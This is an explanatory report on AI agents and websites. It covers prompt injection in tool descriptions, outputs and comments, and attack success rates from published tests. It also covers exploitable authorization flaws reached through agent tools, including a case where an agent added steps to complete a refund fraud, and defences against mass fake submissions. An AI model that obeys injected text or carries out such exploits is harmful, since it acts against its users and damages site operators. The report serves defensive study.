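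An agent has to follow some of the instructions it reads on websites, such as an instruction on an office's page to attach a lease before submitting an application, so it can't protect itself by ignoring them all. It has to judge which instructions are part of the user's task, and an attacker can write instructions that appear to be part of that task.

If injected text misleads an agent that only writes summaries, the user gets a bad summary and can check it against the page. A misled agent that can also file forms might ask an office to cancel a shopkeeper's permit, and the office may do so and notify the landlord before the shopkeeper finds out. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells an agent to forward a month of the user's messages. The same email can work on any agent that summarises an inbox containing it, so the attacker doesn't need to pick a victim.

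Most of the checks in the previous two sections don't detect this, because the request comes from the genuine agent with a valid login, token and signature.

### Where the text can be

Huang's slides on WebMCP list three places where an attacker can put instructions. One is a tool's name, description or list of inputs. The agent reads these to decide which tool to use, so a hostile tool can influence an agent that never calls it. In this case the attacker is usually the site operator or someone who has gained control of the site.

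A tool's output can also contain instructions. This can happen even when the site's operator is honest and the tool works correctly, because the output may include a review or comment that a stranger wrote. The rival's comment about the shop reaches the agent this way.

The third place is the input to a tool, when the site has its own agent. If the permit office uses a language model to sort applications, an applicant can write instructions to it in the box for additional remarks. The likely victim is then the office, or another applicant whose records the office's agent can change. The shopkeeper's agent might also deliver the attack by copying a supplier's note into the form without detecting the instructions in it.

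Khodayari and colleagues found 48 injections that tried to make automated hiring systems favour a candidate. They also note that customer-support agents are more likely than crawlers or search systems to have access to user data and internal systems, so even rare injections could do harm.

A site can also get an agent to submit more information than the task needs without hiding any instruction. Huang describes a dress-search tool that asks for a size and a price, and another version that also asks for the user's age and location and whether she is pregnant. An agent that knows these facts from earlier conversations may fill them in, and the site can then build a profile of her. A filter for injected instructions would not flag the request. Chrome (2026) recommends that agent developers add a separate check that allows personal information in a tool call only when the tool strictly needs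 it.

### Attacks demonstrated and attacks found

In July 2026, *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) showed that a prompt injection could lead Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Fable 5, to run untrusted code without asking the user. The researcher had asked the agent to summarise a software repository that contained only a simple introductory file. Untrusted code could change anything the agent's account can change, so a request to read a repository could lead to changes the user did not ask for.

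The attack was a demonstration and did not work reliably. In two of the ten runs, the agent inspected the code carefully and refused to run it. Safety classifiers, which are separate programs that look for dangerous content, triggered in four. veganmosfet judged Fable 5 probably more robust than the older Claude Opus 4.8, which ran the code more consistently. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable.

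Injected text also appears on ordinary websites. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and added pages from two services that scan internet servers. They confirmed 15,387 injections. Of those in the Common Crawl data, site operators had planted 80.6 per cent, often to keep AI systems from copying their content, and only 1.8 per cent came from users' comments and similar posts.

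One common type of injection is meant to change what agents submit. Khodayari and colleagues counted 2,499 injections that ask an AI system to include a telltale word or phrase in its output, so that the site can recognise it. Sites place them in application forms, forums, support chats and sign-up pages. An agent that follows one adds text that its user didn't write and may not notice. The site's operator may have a good reason to want to know that an agent filled in a form, but an attacker could use the same method to alter an address or an amount.

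Attempts to steal information were much rarer, with 13 cases on 10 hosts. Another 157 injections were meant to make an agent run commands, including some that would delete a database. About 70 per cent of all the injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, so a user watching the agent work wouldn't see them.

The scan probably missed many attacks because it searched for 3,963 known phrases and close variants. A plausible instruction written in ordinary language could go undetected. The scan also covered public pages, while an agent handling permits or email reads pages behind a login. It counted planted text but did not show whether any agent had followed it on a real site.

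Google ran a similar search, and many of its early matches were research papers and articles about prompt injection. After Google's Gemini model and human reviewers removed false matches, the remaining text included pranks, attempts to deter agents, search-engine manipulation and some malicious attacks, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports that Google found few of the advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025. But detections of malicious attacks rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a summary by daily.dev, a news site for programmers. Google excluded social media, which it left for a separate study, so the results provide little evidence about sites where strangers write most of the text.

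### How often do attacks succeed?

Whether text can make an agent submit something its user did not want depends heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan, a security company, tests models with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The attacks were chosen from public competitions because they worked on several models. Each one tries to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as deleting data or sending money. Anthropic published the results in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, its report on the tests it carried out for that model.

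An attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1 per cent of cases with one attempt and 1.0 per cent with 15. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were 0.4 and 4.8 per cent. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate after 15 attempts, at 9.2 per cent, and most were between 24 and 53 per cent. The Claude models ran without safeguards designed for prompt injection. Gray Swan tested the others through their public services, which may have included such safeguards.

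Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred when the agent controlled a computer through its screen. The attacker succeeded in 4.1 per cent of those cases after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3 per cent in coding and none when the agent called tools. This is encouraging for sites that offer tools, but the tasks also differed, so the interface may not explain all of the difference.

Results on a fixed set of attacks, like this one, can quickly go out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent when Anthropic released it. The 4.8 per cent in the later system card is for the same model, but by then Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and changed how it ran the tests.

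Anthropic also reports tests in which the attacker adapts. In the coding and screen-control tests, Gray Swan's software refined its attacks on the same scenarios later used for testing. For the browser test, Anthropic reused attacks that professional testers had developed against an older Claude model. The table below gives the results for Fable 5.1.

| What the agent was doing | Attempts | Successful attempts without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
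|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Controlling a computer through its screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Using a browser | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% |

The stronger attacker had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. With safeguards on, it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The change was even greater for Opus 5 without safeguards, where the attack success rate rose from 2.68 per cent with the earlier attacker to 90.93 per cent with the stronger one. A low score therefore shows that a model resisted a particular attacker, and a better attacker may succeed far more often.

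Anthropic considers these conditions more favourable to the attacker than real ones. A stranger posting a comment usually can't practise on the user's exact setup, and repeated attempts are more likely to be noticed. But many people use the same few agents, so an attacker can buy a subscription and practise on a similar setup.

The coding results also show a problem with combining safeguards. If a classifier detects possible cybersecurity misuse, Anthropic's system passes the request from Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8. Without injection safeguards, the stronger attacker succeeded only on requests passed to Opus 4.8, and never on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may have received the easier cases, because the classifier decided which requests to pass on. Still, someone who chooses an agent for its resistance to injection may sometimes get a less resistant model.

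Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the figures in the table are one version old. Opus 5.5, released in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but the card also describes it as more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

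When it released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*. OpenAI acknowledged the following month that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) expects attacks to keep changing as agents do more.

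### Why a low rate still matters

An agent that meets many attacks has many chances to fail. If each encounter has the same probability *p* of success for the attacker, and the encounters are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* encounters is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With a 1 per cent chance per encounter and 100 encounters, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent.

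| Chance per encounter | 100 encounters | 1,000 encounters | 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

In practice, repeated attacks on an agent aren't fully independent. VentureBeat reported an early 2026 test of Claude Opus 4.6 in which a single attack on an agent controlling a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Over 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the attacker would have reached 78.6 per cent by the eighth attempt. Some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts in those added little.

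If 10,000 agents read the same review and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of following its instructions, the attacker can expect about ten successes on average, whether or not the agents' failures are independent. A review costs almost nothing to post, so ten may be enough to make the attack worthwhile. The site operator could then have ten payments or filings to reverse, each from a customer who did nothing unusual.

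The risk depends on how many attacks an agent encounters, not how many pages it reads. Khodayari and colleagues' scan of Common Crawl found injections on about one page in 124,000. An agent reading 100 pages at random would probably encounter none, but agents don't read pages at random, and an attacker can put text on a popular product's page or send it straight to the user's inbox.

With safeguards on, no attack in the browser test succeeded against Fable 5.1 in any of the 110 scenarios, but a test of this size can't rule out a low success rate. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that agents meet, the result would be consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with success in up to about 2.7 per cent of such scenarios. Attackers also choose their methods, so the next attack isn't a random draw.

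### Which defences work, and whose job are they?

Some defences depend on the site operator, some on the agent's developer, and most on both.

| Defence | The site operator's part | The agent developer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted content | Label tools that return strangers' text | Keep that text separate and tell the model to treat it as data |
| Filtering | Screen what users post | Check incoming text and outgoing calls |
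| Separating reading from acting | Offer separate tools and scopes for reading and filing | Keep write tools away from the part that reads outside text |
| Restricting tools | Limit who can call each tool | Limit the agent to the sites and tools the task needs |
| Confirmation | Describe the effect and check the approval | Show the user the actual request and wait |

Marking has some experimental support. In 5,200 trials, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise web pages that contained injected instructions. Some smaller models followed the instructions in up to 8 per cent of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, which gave clues that some text was a comment or a hidden note, the rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent. The study didn't test whether the same clues would stop an agent from filing a form.

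Chrome's guidance for developers describes two ways to mark outside text before the model reads it. The first puts the text between special markers. This adds little overhead, but an attacker who guesses the closing marker can make the rest of the text look trusted. The second encodes the text in Base64, which represents it as letters, digits and symbols. An attacker can't forge a marker in that form, but the encoded text is about a third longer, and the model can still follow instructions in it after decoding it. The guidance rates the encoding as suitable for high-risk uses but gives no measured attack rates for either method.

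A site can mark untrusted text with the `untrustedContentHint` described earlier. Search Engine Journal's *The WebMCP Tools You Expose To Agents* argues that marking reviews and comments is the site operator's job, much as cleaning up form input has long been. But marking is weaker protection, because a site that removes code from a comment can be sure that browsers won't run it, while a site that labels a comment depends on the agent to act on the label. A hostile site also has no reason to label its own text. The permit office can protect agents more reliably by leaving comments out of any tool that doesn't need them, such as a permit renewal tool that only has to return a receipt.

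Filters and classifiers are the best-measured defences, and their results vary widely. Anthropic's probes inspect what tools return before the model acts on it. In the coding test, they cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 56.87 to 12.80 per cent. They made no difference in the screen-control test, where the rate was already very low. In the browser test, a second classifier also checked the agent's actions, and the probes and classifier together stopped every attack on Fable 5.1. One attack succeeded against the older Fable 5, after the system had switched to Opus 4.8.

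Some filters work much better than others, so a developer who reports only that an agent "has filters" gives readers little idea of how well it is protected. According to Anthropic, an adaptive attacker in late 2025 succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 8.0 per cent of browser attacks without safeguards, 7.6 per cent with older safeguards and 1.4 per cent with newer ones.

Separating reading from acting could limit the damage even when the model is fooled. One part of the agent could read the office's public pages and pass only specific values, such as the fee and the deadline, to another part that files the renewal. The reading part would have no access to write tools. A comment telling agents to cancel the permit couldn't then lead directly to a cancellation. It might still cause the reading part to report a false fee, so the filing part would have to check values against a trusted source. None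 of the published attack rates above isolates the effect of this design, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning.

Chrome suggests a related check in which a second model, which it calls a critic, compares the planned call with the user's request, usually without seeing the outside text. The critic could detect a cancellation when the user had asked to renew. An unwanted three-year renewal would be harder to detect if the user hadn't mentioned a term.

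Restricting an agent's tools gives a firm guarantee, but only about those tools. An agent with a read-only token can't file anything, whatever instructions a comment contains. But an agent that has to file a renewal needs a token that allows filing, and injected text may then lead it to change the term or the permit number. Yang, Hu and colleagues found that limits also block useful work.

Chrome recommends limiting which sites an agent can reach during a task. This helps when text injected on one site is meant to cause an action on another, such as a comment on the permit office's site that sends the agent to the user's bank. It doesn't help when the text and the action are on the same site, as with the rival's comment.

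Confirmation should work best when the injected act is very different from what the user asked for. A shopkeeper who asked when a permit expires has good reason to stop if asked to confirm a cancellation. But a shopkeeper who asked for a renewal may not notice the wrong term on the renewal form, and people often approve familiar prompts without reading them. Confirmation also has to cover every way the agent can act. In veganmosfet's demonstration, the agent ran the code without asking.

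An agent may have read hostile text in an email or on another site before it reached the permit office's website, so the office can't make the agent safe by cleaning up its own pages. But it can compare each filing with an approval the user gave for that exact form. A cancellation prompted by hostile text then fails even if the agent tries to submit it. The attack could still succeed if the agent changed the form before the user approved it and the user didn't notice.

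## Can attackers reach a website's own flaws through its agent interface?

An attacker can usually reach a website's existing flaws through its agent interface. In tests published in October 2026, each of three commercial agents let a malicious user exploit at least 38 of 44 known flaws through a typical set of tools. The results depended much more on the design of the tools than on the choice of agent.

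The attacker here is the agent's own user or someone who has stolen that user's credential. The agent follows the attacker's instructions, and the target is the site or other people's records on it. In a prompt injection attack, by contrast, a stranger turns an agent against its user.

### Why knowing the caller isn't enough

A shopkeeper could log in to the permit office's website and ask an agent to cancel a permit, but give a rival's permit number. The token is genuine and has the scope for filing, and the office knows which account sent the request. If the server doesn't check that the permit belongs to that account, it will cancel the rival's permit.

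A scope such as `permits:file` covers a kind of action, not particular records. The office therefore has to look up the permit and check whether this account may cancel it. The answer can differ between callers and change over time:

| Who calls, with a valid token | What the request would change | Should the office accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| The shopkeeper | The shopkeeper's own permit | Yes |
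| The shopkeeper | A rival's permit | No |
| An accountant | The permit of a client who has authorized the accountant | Yes |
| The same accountant | The same permit, after the client has withdrawn that authority | No |

If a website fails to check who owns a permit, its pages can hide the flaw by showing a shopkeeper buttons only for their own permits. Anyone able to write a request by hand could still enter the number of a rival's permit. If an agent tool takes the permit number as an input, the attacker only has to type that number into a chat.

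This check keeps a thief with the shopkeeper's stolen credential away from other people's permits. The thief can still cancel the shopkeeper's own permit, because the account is allowed to do that.

### How many flaws remain exploitable?

In *The Agent in the Middle*, Yang and Hu tested whether an agent or its tools hinder an attacker who already knows about a flaw. They collected 44 documented flaws from 12 families of web application, including the shop software PrestaShop, plugins for the publishing system WordPress, and training applications with deliberate flaws. Fifteen flaws involved breaking a rule, such as one about who owns a record or which step must come first. Another 18 depended on an exact hostile input, and 11 on access to files or other protected resources. The researchers ran the tests on isolated copies of the applications.

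They gave each application three agent interfaces:

- Endpoint tools: one tool for each documented endpoint, with its original inputs.
- Task tools: one tool for each job a user might want done, with a limited set of inputs. This is closest to the usual style of an MCP server.
- A plain-language tool: a single tool that accepts a written request. A language model on the server matches the request to one of a fixed set of operations, fills in the inputs and drops whatever doesn't fit.

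The interface designers worked from ordinary uses of each application and never saw the flaws, so they couldn't build the interfaces to block them. The researchers tried each attack with a script as well as with an agent, to separate what the interface allowed from what the agent did. An agent had five tries at each request, and the request counted as a success if any try worked. The researchers judged success by what happened in the application and ignored what the agent reported.

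The results below are for Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 5.5.

| Interface | Flaws still exploitable, of 44 | Legitimate tasks lost, of 50 | Attempts at legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint tools | 42 (95%) | 4 | 89% |
| Task tools | 40 (91%) | 8 | 82% |
| Plain-language tool | 17 (39%) | 27 | 41% |

Task tools left two fewer flaws exploitable than endpoint tools, but they supported four fewer legitimate tasks. The plain-language tool left 23 fewer flaws exploitable than the task tools, though much of this apparent safety came from doing less, as it supported 19 fewer legitimate tasks than they did.

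All three interfaces supported the same 21 tasks, which corresponded to 17 of the flaws. Of those 17, attackers could exploit 16 through endpoint tools, 15 through task tools and 9 through the plain-language tool. For six of the eight flaws they couldn't exploit through the plain-language tool, the request reached the right operation but the server dropped the hostile input on the way. Tight limits on inputs can therefore block some attacks while keeping the task available, but the flaw remains in the application and attackers may be able to reach it by another route.

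The 91 per cent doesn't estimate the share of flaws on live sites that an agent could reach, because the 44 flaws are not a random sample of those on the web and Yang and Hu built the interfaces themselves. The study also left out agents that operate a site through its pages.

### When a lower attack rate only means more mistakes

Yang and Hu compared three agents using the task tools:

| Agent and model | Flaws exploited, of 44 | Attempts at legitimate tasks completed |
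|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 82% |
| Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | 83% |
| Grok Build, Grok 4.7 | 38 | 76% |

Grok Build looks slightly safer, but it failed to complete two attacks because it sent malformed calls or stopped partway through long tasks involving files and other resources, not because it recognised and refused them. Similar errors also led it to complete fewer ordinary tasks. When the researchers doubled its limits on calls, text and time, one of the two attacks succeeded. The next release of the agent may not make these errors, so a site operator who relied on them could lose that protection. A difference of two cases is also small enough to be chance.

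Agent refusals did not make any flaw unreachable through the task tools, even though some requests openly stated the harmful goal. The agents had no added security instructions, and stricter instructions might change this result. The agents sometimes altered an attacker's request. Claude Code changed a minor detail, such as an outer file name, in four of its 40 successful attacks.

In one case the agent made the attack easier. A training application had a flaw that let a customer get a refund without returning the goods. The attacker asked for only one step, which would have failed on its own. Claude Code worked out the missing earlier steps and carried them out, and the application paid the refund. Each was an ordinary call that the interface allowed, so checking whether any single tool was available would not have revealed the attack.

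The researchers approved every tool call automatically, because a malicious user would do the same. A confirmation prompt can protect users from their agents, but a site can't rely on it to stop a user who wants the harmful result.

### Asana's MCP server

The project management software company Asana released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could use their project data through AI applications. On 4 June it found a bug that could have shown one customer's data to another customer's users. The bug seems to have been there since the release, according to the security company UpGuard (2025), which quoted Asana's notice to customers.

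In a later quarterly filing, Asana blamed "a flaw in the implementation of our Model Context Protocol feature". Lyons reported for The Register that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error. A faulty check on which customer owns a record would cause this kind of exposure, but so would other errors, such as mixing up stored results.

The bug affected about 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. It could have exposed only the projects, tasks and other items that the affected customer's MCP users had permission to reach. Asana said the incident was not a hack, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had exploited the bug or seen another customer's data.

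Asana took the server offline and fixed the code. On its status page, it described the outage as maintenance from 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June, the day it notified customers. The server returned on 17 June, according to *Outage in Asana* (2025) from IsDown, which keeps copies of such notices. Customers had to reconnect by hand and could ask for logs to see whether their data had crossed into another account.

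Asana's public statements concern access to data. They don't establish whether one customer could also have changed another's projects.

### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook is a discussion site where AI agents post, comment and vote. Its founder said that AI had written all its code. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database without logging in.

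Moltbook's pages contained a key to a database hosted by Supabase. Supabase designs such keys to be public because row-level security rules in the database normally limit which records each caller can read or change. Moltbook hadn't set up those rules, so anyone with the key could read or change any record. The database held about 4.75 million records, including access tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some conversations contained keys for other companies' services.

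Wiz reported the problem late on 31 January 2026, and Moltbook closed the last gap just under three hours later, after several rounds of fixes. Moltbook first blocked access to the most sensitive tables, but Wiz found it could still change posts and confirmed this by editing a live one. Moltbook closed that gap 13 minutes after Wiz discovered it. Wiz doesn't say when the exposure began. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently, so others may have too.

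Anyone who edited a popular post during that time could have planted a prompt injection for thousands of agents to read. An outsider could also have copied an agent's token and posted under its name through the normal interface, and the request would have looked genuine. Closing an exposed database doesn't cancel tokens that someone has already copied, so the site also has to replace them.

The attack on Moltbook's database bypassed the interface that agents use for posting. Better tool descriptions or stricter inputs there wouldn't have prevented it, because the database accepted changes from people who had never used a tool.

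### How often are the checks missing?

Two larger studies suggest that weak checks are common beyond Asana and Moltbook. In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 MCP servers on the public internet and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. Some let an outsider interfere with database queries or reach files and internal systems. Of the servers tested, 91.8 per cent didn't use OAuth.

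The OAuth figure sounds worse than it is. MCP makes OAuth optional, a server that only searches public documents may not need it, and some servers may check callers in another way. Many of the servers were probably also experiments, since 41.6 per cent of those Padilla confirmed in one round had disappeared three days later.

In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,137 MCP servers and tested some of them while they were running. In 46.4 per cent, including popular projects, authorization was missing or the server stored one caller's authorization and reused it for later calls, whoever made them.

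Suppose an accounting firm runs an MCP server that its clients' agents use to file for permits. A shopkeeper logs in through the server once, and the server keeps the access token it receives. If the server doesn't check who makes the next call, another client's agent can file under the shopkeeper's account. The permit office sees a valid token and can't tell that the caller has changed. The danger depends on who can reach the server, so it is smaller when the server runs on one person's computer and only that person's agent uses it.

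### What should the server check on every call?

Each check below addresses a failure from the studies or incidents above.

| Question for the server | At the permit office | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who is making this call? | Verify the token each time, and never reuse an earlier caller's authorization | Huang and colleagues found missing or reused authorization in almost half of servers |
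| May this caller do this to this record? | Compare the account with the permit's holder and anyone the holder has authorized | A valid login doesn't show who owns a record |
| Does the task need these inputs, and are they within limits? | Accept a term of one to three years, and calculate the fee on the server | In six of Yang and Hu's cases, the attack failed because the server dropped the hostile input |
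| Does the record's current state allow this? | Refuse to refund a fee until the office has cancelled the permit | An agent completed a refund attack by supplying the missing steps |
| Do the same rules apply by every route? | Apply them to the web page, the API, the tools and the database | Moltbook's database accepted changes from anyone |

As with the check on an approval, the server has to run these checks when it is about to make the change. Checking only the user's first instruction isn't enough, because the agent may add steps later. Yang and Hu recommend enforcing the rules on each request throughout a task, using the application's current state. They didn't repair the flawed applications and repeat the attacks, so they didn't measure how much these checks would help. The argument for the checks is that the attacks succeeded through requests the application should have refused.

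Moltbook's repair showed that reading and writing records need separate rules. An office that stops outsiders from viewing permits may still let them change one. Even if all the routes check access through one shared function, the database should have its own rules in case another program bypasses that function.

An operator who tests the site only with an agent may miss a flaw because the agent makes a mistake. Yang and Hu therefore suggest testing what the interface permits separately from what an agent manages to do, and checking the application itself for the effect. The permit office could create two test accounts and use one to request the other's permits, first with a plain script and then through an agent. It should also run legitimate renewals in the same test, so that a broken tool isn't mistaken for a secure one.

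## Can a website keep out false, mass or unwanted submissions by agents?

A website can make false and mass submissions slower and more expensive, but stricter checks also turn away honest people. A site can also refuse all agents. In the United States, it is allowed to block them and to forbid them in its terms of service, but anti-hacking law may help it less. In August 2026, a federal appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win under that law against the maker of a shopping agent that runs in the customer's browser.

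A submission written by a language model can be genuine. If a shopkeeper asks an agent to object to a new parking rule and approves the text, the objection is the shopkeeper's. An objection filed in a shopkeeper's name is false if the shopkeeper doesn't exist or never agreed to it.

### Why numbers matter

A single false permit application leaves the office with one record to correct. On some other sites, false submissions do harm by inflating a total. A petition may need a set number of signatures to get a reply, and a product with many good reviews sells better. Registration totals can also mislead. Wiz counted only about 17,000 human owners behind Moltbook's 1.5 million agents.

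When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it must consider the points people raise in public comments. The comments are not supposed to work like votes, so a thousand copies of one argument should carry no more weight than one copy. But politicians and journalists quote the totals, and staff have to sort through the copies to find the points that matter.

The best-known case dates from 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission was preparing to repeal its net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The New York Attorney General's 2021 report found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments the commission received were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies spent $4.2 million to generate over 8.5 million comments for repeal, most of them in the names of real people who hadn't agreed. A 19-year-old college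 student used automated software to send more than 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

The industry campaign paid about 50 cents a comment and the student paid almost nothing, so faking comments was already cheap before AI agents existed. But many of the comments repeated the same text, which made them easy to group. Language models can avoid this by wording each comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used one to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and sent them to a federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments on the proposal. In a test, people did no better than guessing when they tried to tell them from genuine comments.

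An agent can also handle the checks that follow. It can open a mailbox, click a confirmation link, answer a follow-up question and retry when a form rejects an entry. Each of these steps used to require a person or a program written for that site.

In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air-quality regulator voted 7 to 5 against rules meant to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules had come through CiviClick, a campaign platform that advertises its use of AI. When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the people named on the comments, at least three replied that they hadn't written them.

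Three replies aren't enough to tell how many of the 20,000 comments were false, and helping real opponents write letters isn't fraud. But a well-written comment looks the same whether or not the person named on it agreed to it, so a regulator may have to contact people to find out.

### What happened at Regulations.gov

Many US federal agencies collect comments through Regulations.gov. The site used to accept comments from outside programs through an API, as well as through its web form, so a campaign group could collect comments on its own website and pass them on. 404 Media reported that in August 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs the site, told developers it would refuse comments sent through the API, except for approved uses by federal agencies.

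This closed the simplest route for a program to send thousands of comments, but an agent can still fill in the web form as a person would. Honest campaign groups also lost a convenient tool and now have to send their supporters to the government's form.

### What do the defences cost honest users?

Most sites need several defences, because each one blocks only some kinds of abuse.

| Defence | What it makes harder | How an attacker can get round it | What it costs honest users |
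|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Sending many entries from one account or network address | Use many accounts and addresses | People who share an office or school network may be blocked together |
| Fee | Every additional entry | Pay it, if the result is worth more | Money, and access for people who can't pay online |
| Email validation | Using a name without a working mailbox | Let an agent open and read many mailboxes | An extra step, and lost entries when the email goes astray |
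| Human review | Obvious fakes and suspicious patterns | Submit varied, plausible text | Delay, and some wrong rejections |
| Account tied to a verified person | Inventing people or opening second accounts | Steal or rent accounts | Anonymity, and access for people without accepted documents |
| Proof of personhood | Getting two credentials for one person | Buy or rent other people's credentials | Enrolment, sometimes with a body scan |

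A fee works best against people with little money. If the 2017 comments had cost 50 cents each, the student would have owed about $3.9 million. The industry campaign's bill would have roughly doubled to $8.5 million, which it might still have paid. Even at 50 cents, some honest commenters would have stayed silent, and a government can hardly charge people for objecting to its rules. A shop can get a similar effect by accepting reviews only from buyers, since a fake reviewer must then buy the product.

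Reviewing large numbers of submissions by hand takes a lot of work. At one minute per comment, the 22 million comments of 2017 would have taken about 180 people a full year to read. Contacting a random sample is far less work. If 300 randomly chosen signers all confirm their signatures, the share of false ones is probably below 1 per cent. But many people won't reply, and silence could mean that a signer is fake or just busy.

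The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes open letters about AI, puts every published signature through email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. It marks a signature as "verified" only after an extra step, such as contacting the signer directly or finding a public statement that the person signed. This process takes little effort from ordinary signers and lets the institute focus on checking prominent names, where a false signature would do the most damage.

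If a site ties each account to a verified person, it can count people instead of email addresses, but the site or an identity provider then knows who signed. Some people won't criticise an employer or a government if they can be identified. Proof of personhood is meant to avoid this problem with a credential showing that its holder is a real person and holds only one such credential, ideally without revealing who they are. World, a company that issues these credentials, scans people's irises to detect anyone who enrols twice.

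Neither method keeps agents out, because a verified person can hand the account or credential to an agent. That may not matter for a petition, since the count is still right if the person agreed to sign and the site accepts one signature per credential. The count is wrong when people sell their credentials or when an agent signs without asking its user. A signed request wouldn't help, because it can show whose software sent it but not how many people that software is acting for.

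There is some informal evidence about which defences stop an agent. In September 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published two emails signed by AI agents. The first describes an attempt to earn about five dollars online within 24 hours, starting with a rented server and a small budget. According to the email, no identity check stopped the agent in 20 hours, because other obstacles came first:

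- Captchas, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs, blocked sign-ups on several sites.
- GitHub refused its network address because it belonged to a data centre.
- A discussion site deleted its post because the account was less than seven days old.
- Payment services would have taken about two days to release any money.

Schneier does not report that anyone checked these claims. One reader suspected that a person posing as an agent had written the emails, and Schneier answered, "Possibly." Even if the account is accurate, it describes one agent with little money and a one-day deadline. An attacker who can wait a week before posting can get past the age limit, and one with more money can rent addresses that don't belong to a data centre.

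The email also complains that a site that blocks all automation treats agents the same whether or not they identify themselves. This criticism is fair whoever wrote it, because if honest agents gain nothing by identifying themselves, their developers have a reason to hide them.

### Forms that try to catch bots

Some sign-up forms contain an instruction meant for bots, which people are expected to ignore. A language model may follow it and so reveal that it is filling in the form. This is prompt injection used to protect the site.

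The second email that Schneier published, signed by an AI agent, gives a count of these traps on Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion sites. Schneier's post does not mention any check of the figures. The agent contacted 497 sites and got answers from 477, of which 257 require new members to write an application. Eight of the 257 forms, about 3 per cent, contained an instruction for bots. One of the eight sites was the largest in the network, so about 13 per cent of all users belonged to a site with such a trap.

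The form on the largest site has an instruction telling bots to submit the answer to a simple sum instead of a normal application. Another site hides its instruction in characters that the browser doesn't display. Only three of the eight traps request a response that a simple program could check, so somebody has to read the applications on the other sites.

Khodayari and colleagues found many more instructions of this kind by scanning the web, a method that doesn't rely on agents' own reports. But neither count measures how many bots the instructions catch.

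A trap like this doesn't affect most people, but it can catch honest applicants. Someone who can't type easily and asks an agent to enter their own words may have their application rejected, because the trap detects the agent and not a false identity. Screen readers can also read the hidden text aloud, depending on how it is hidden.

The traps will probably become less effective because they catch agents that follow instructions from strangers, and developers are training agents not to do that. An agent that ignores instructions in a hostile comment may also ignore the sum on the sign-up form. The traps would then mainly catch older and cheaper models.

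### Amazon sues Perplexity

A site that doesn't want agents may go to court when its technical barriers fail. The leading US case concerns Comet, a web browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon for the user.

Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release, and again afterwards, that it wouldn't allow the company's AI products in its store. The dispute centered on the User-Agent header, which an agent can use to identify itself. Amazon alleged that Comet sent the same header text as Google's Chrome browser, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon therefore couldn't use the header to tell the Assistant from a person shopping with Chrome. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the header after Amazon first blocked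 the Assistant.

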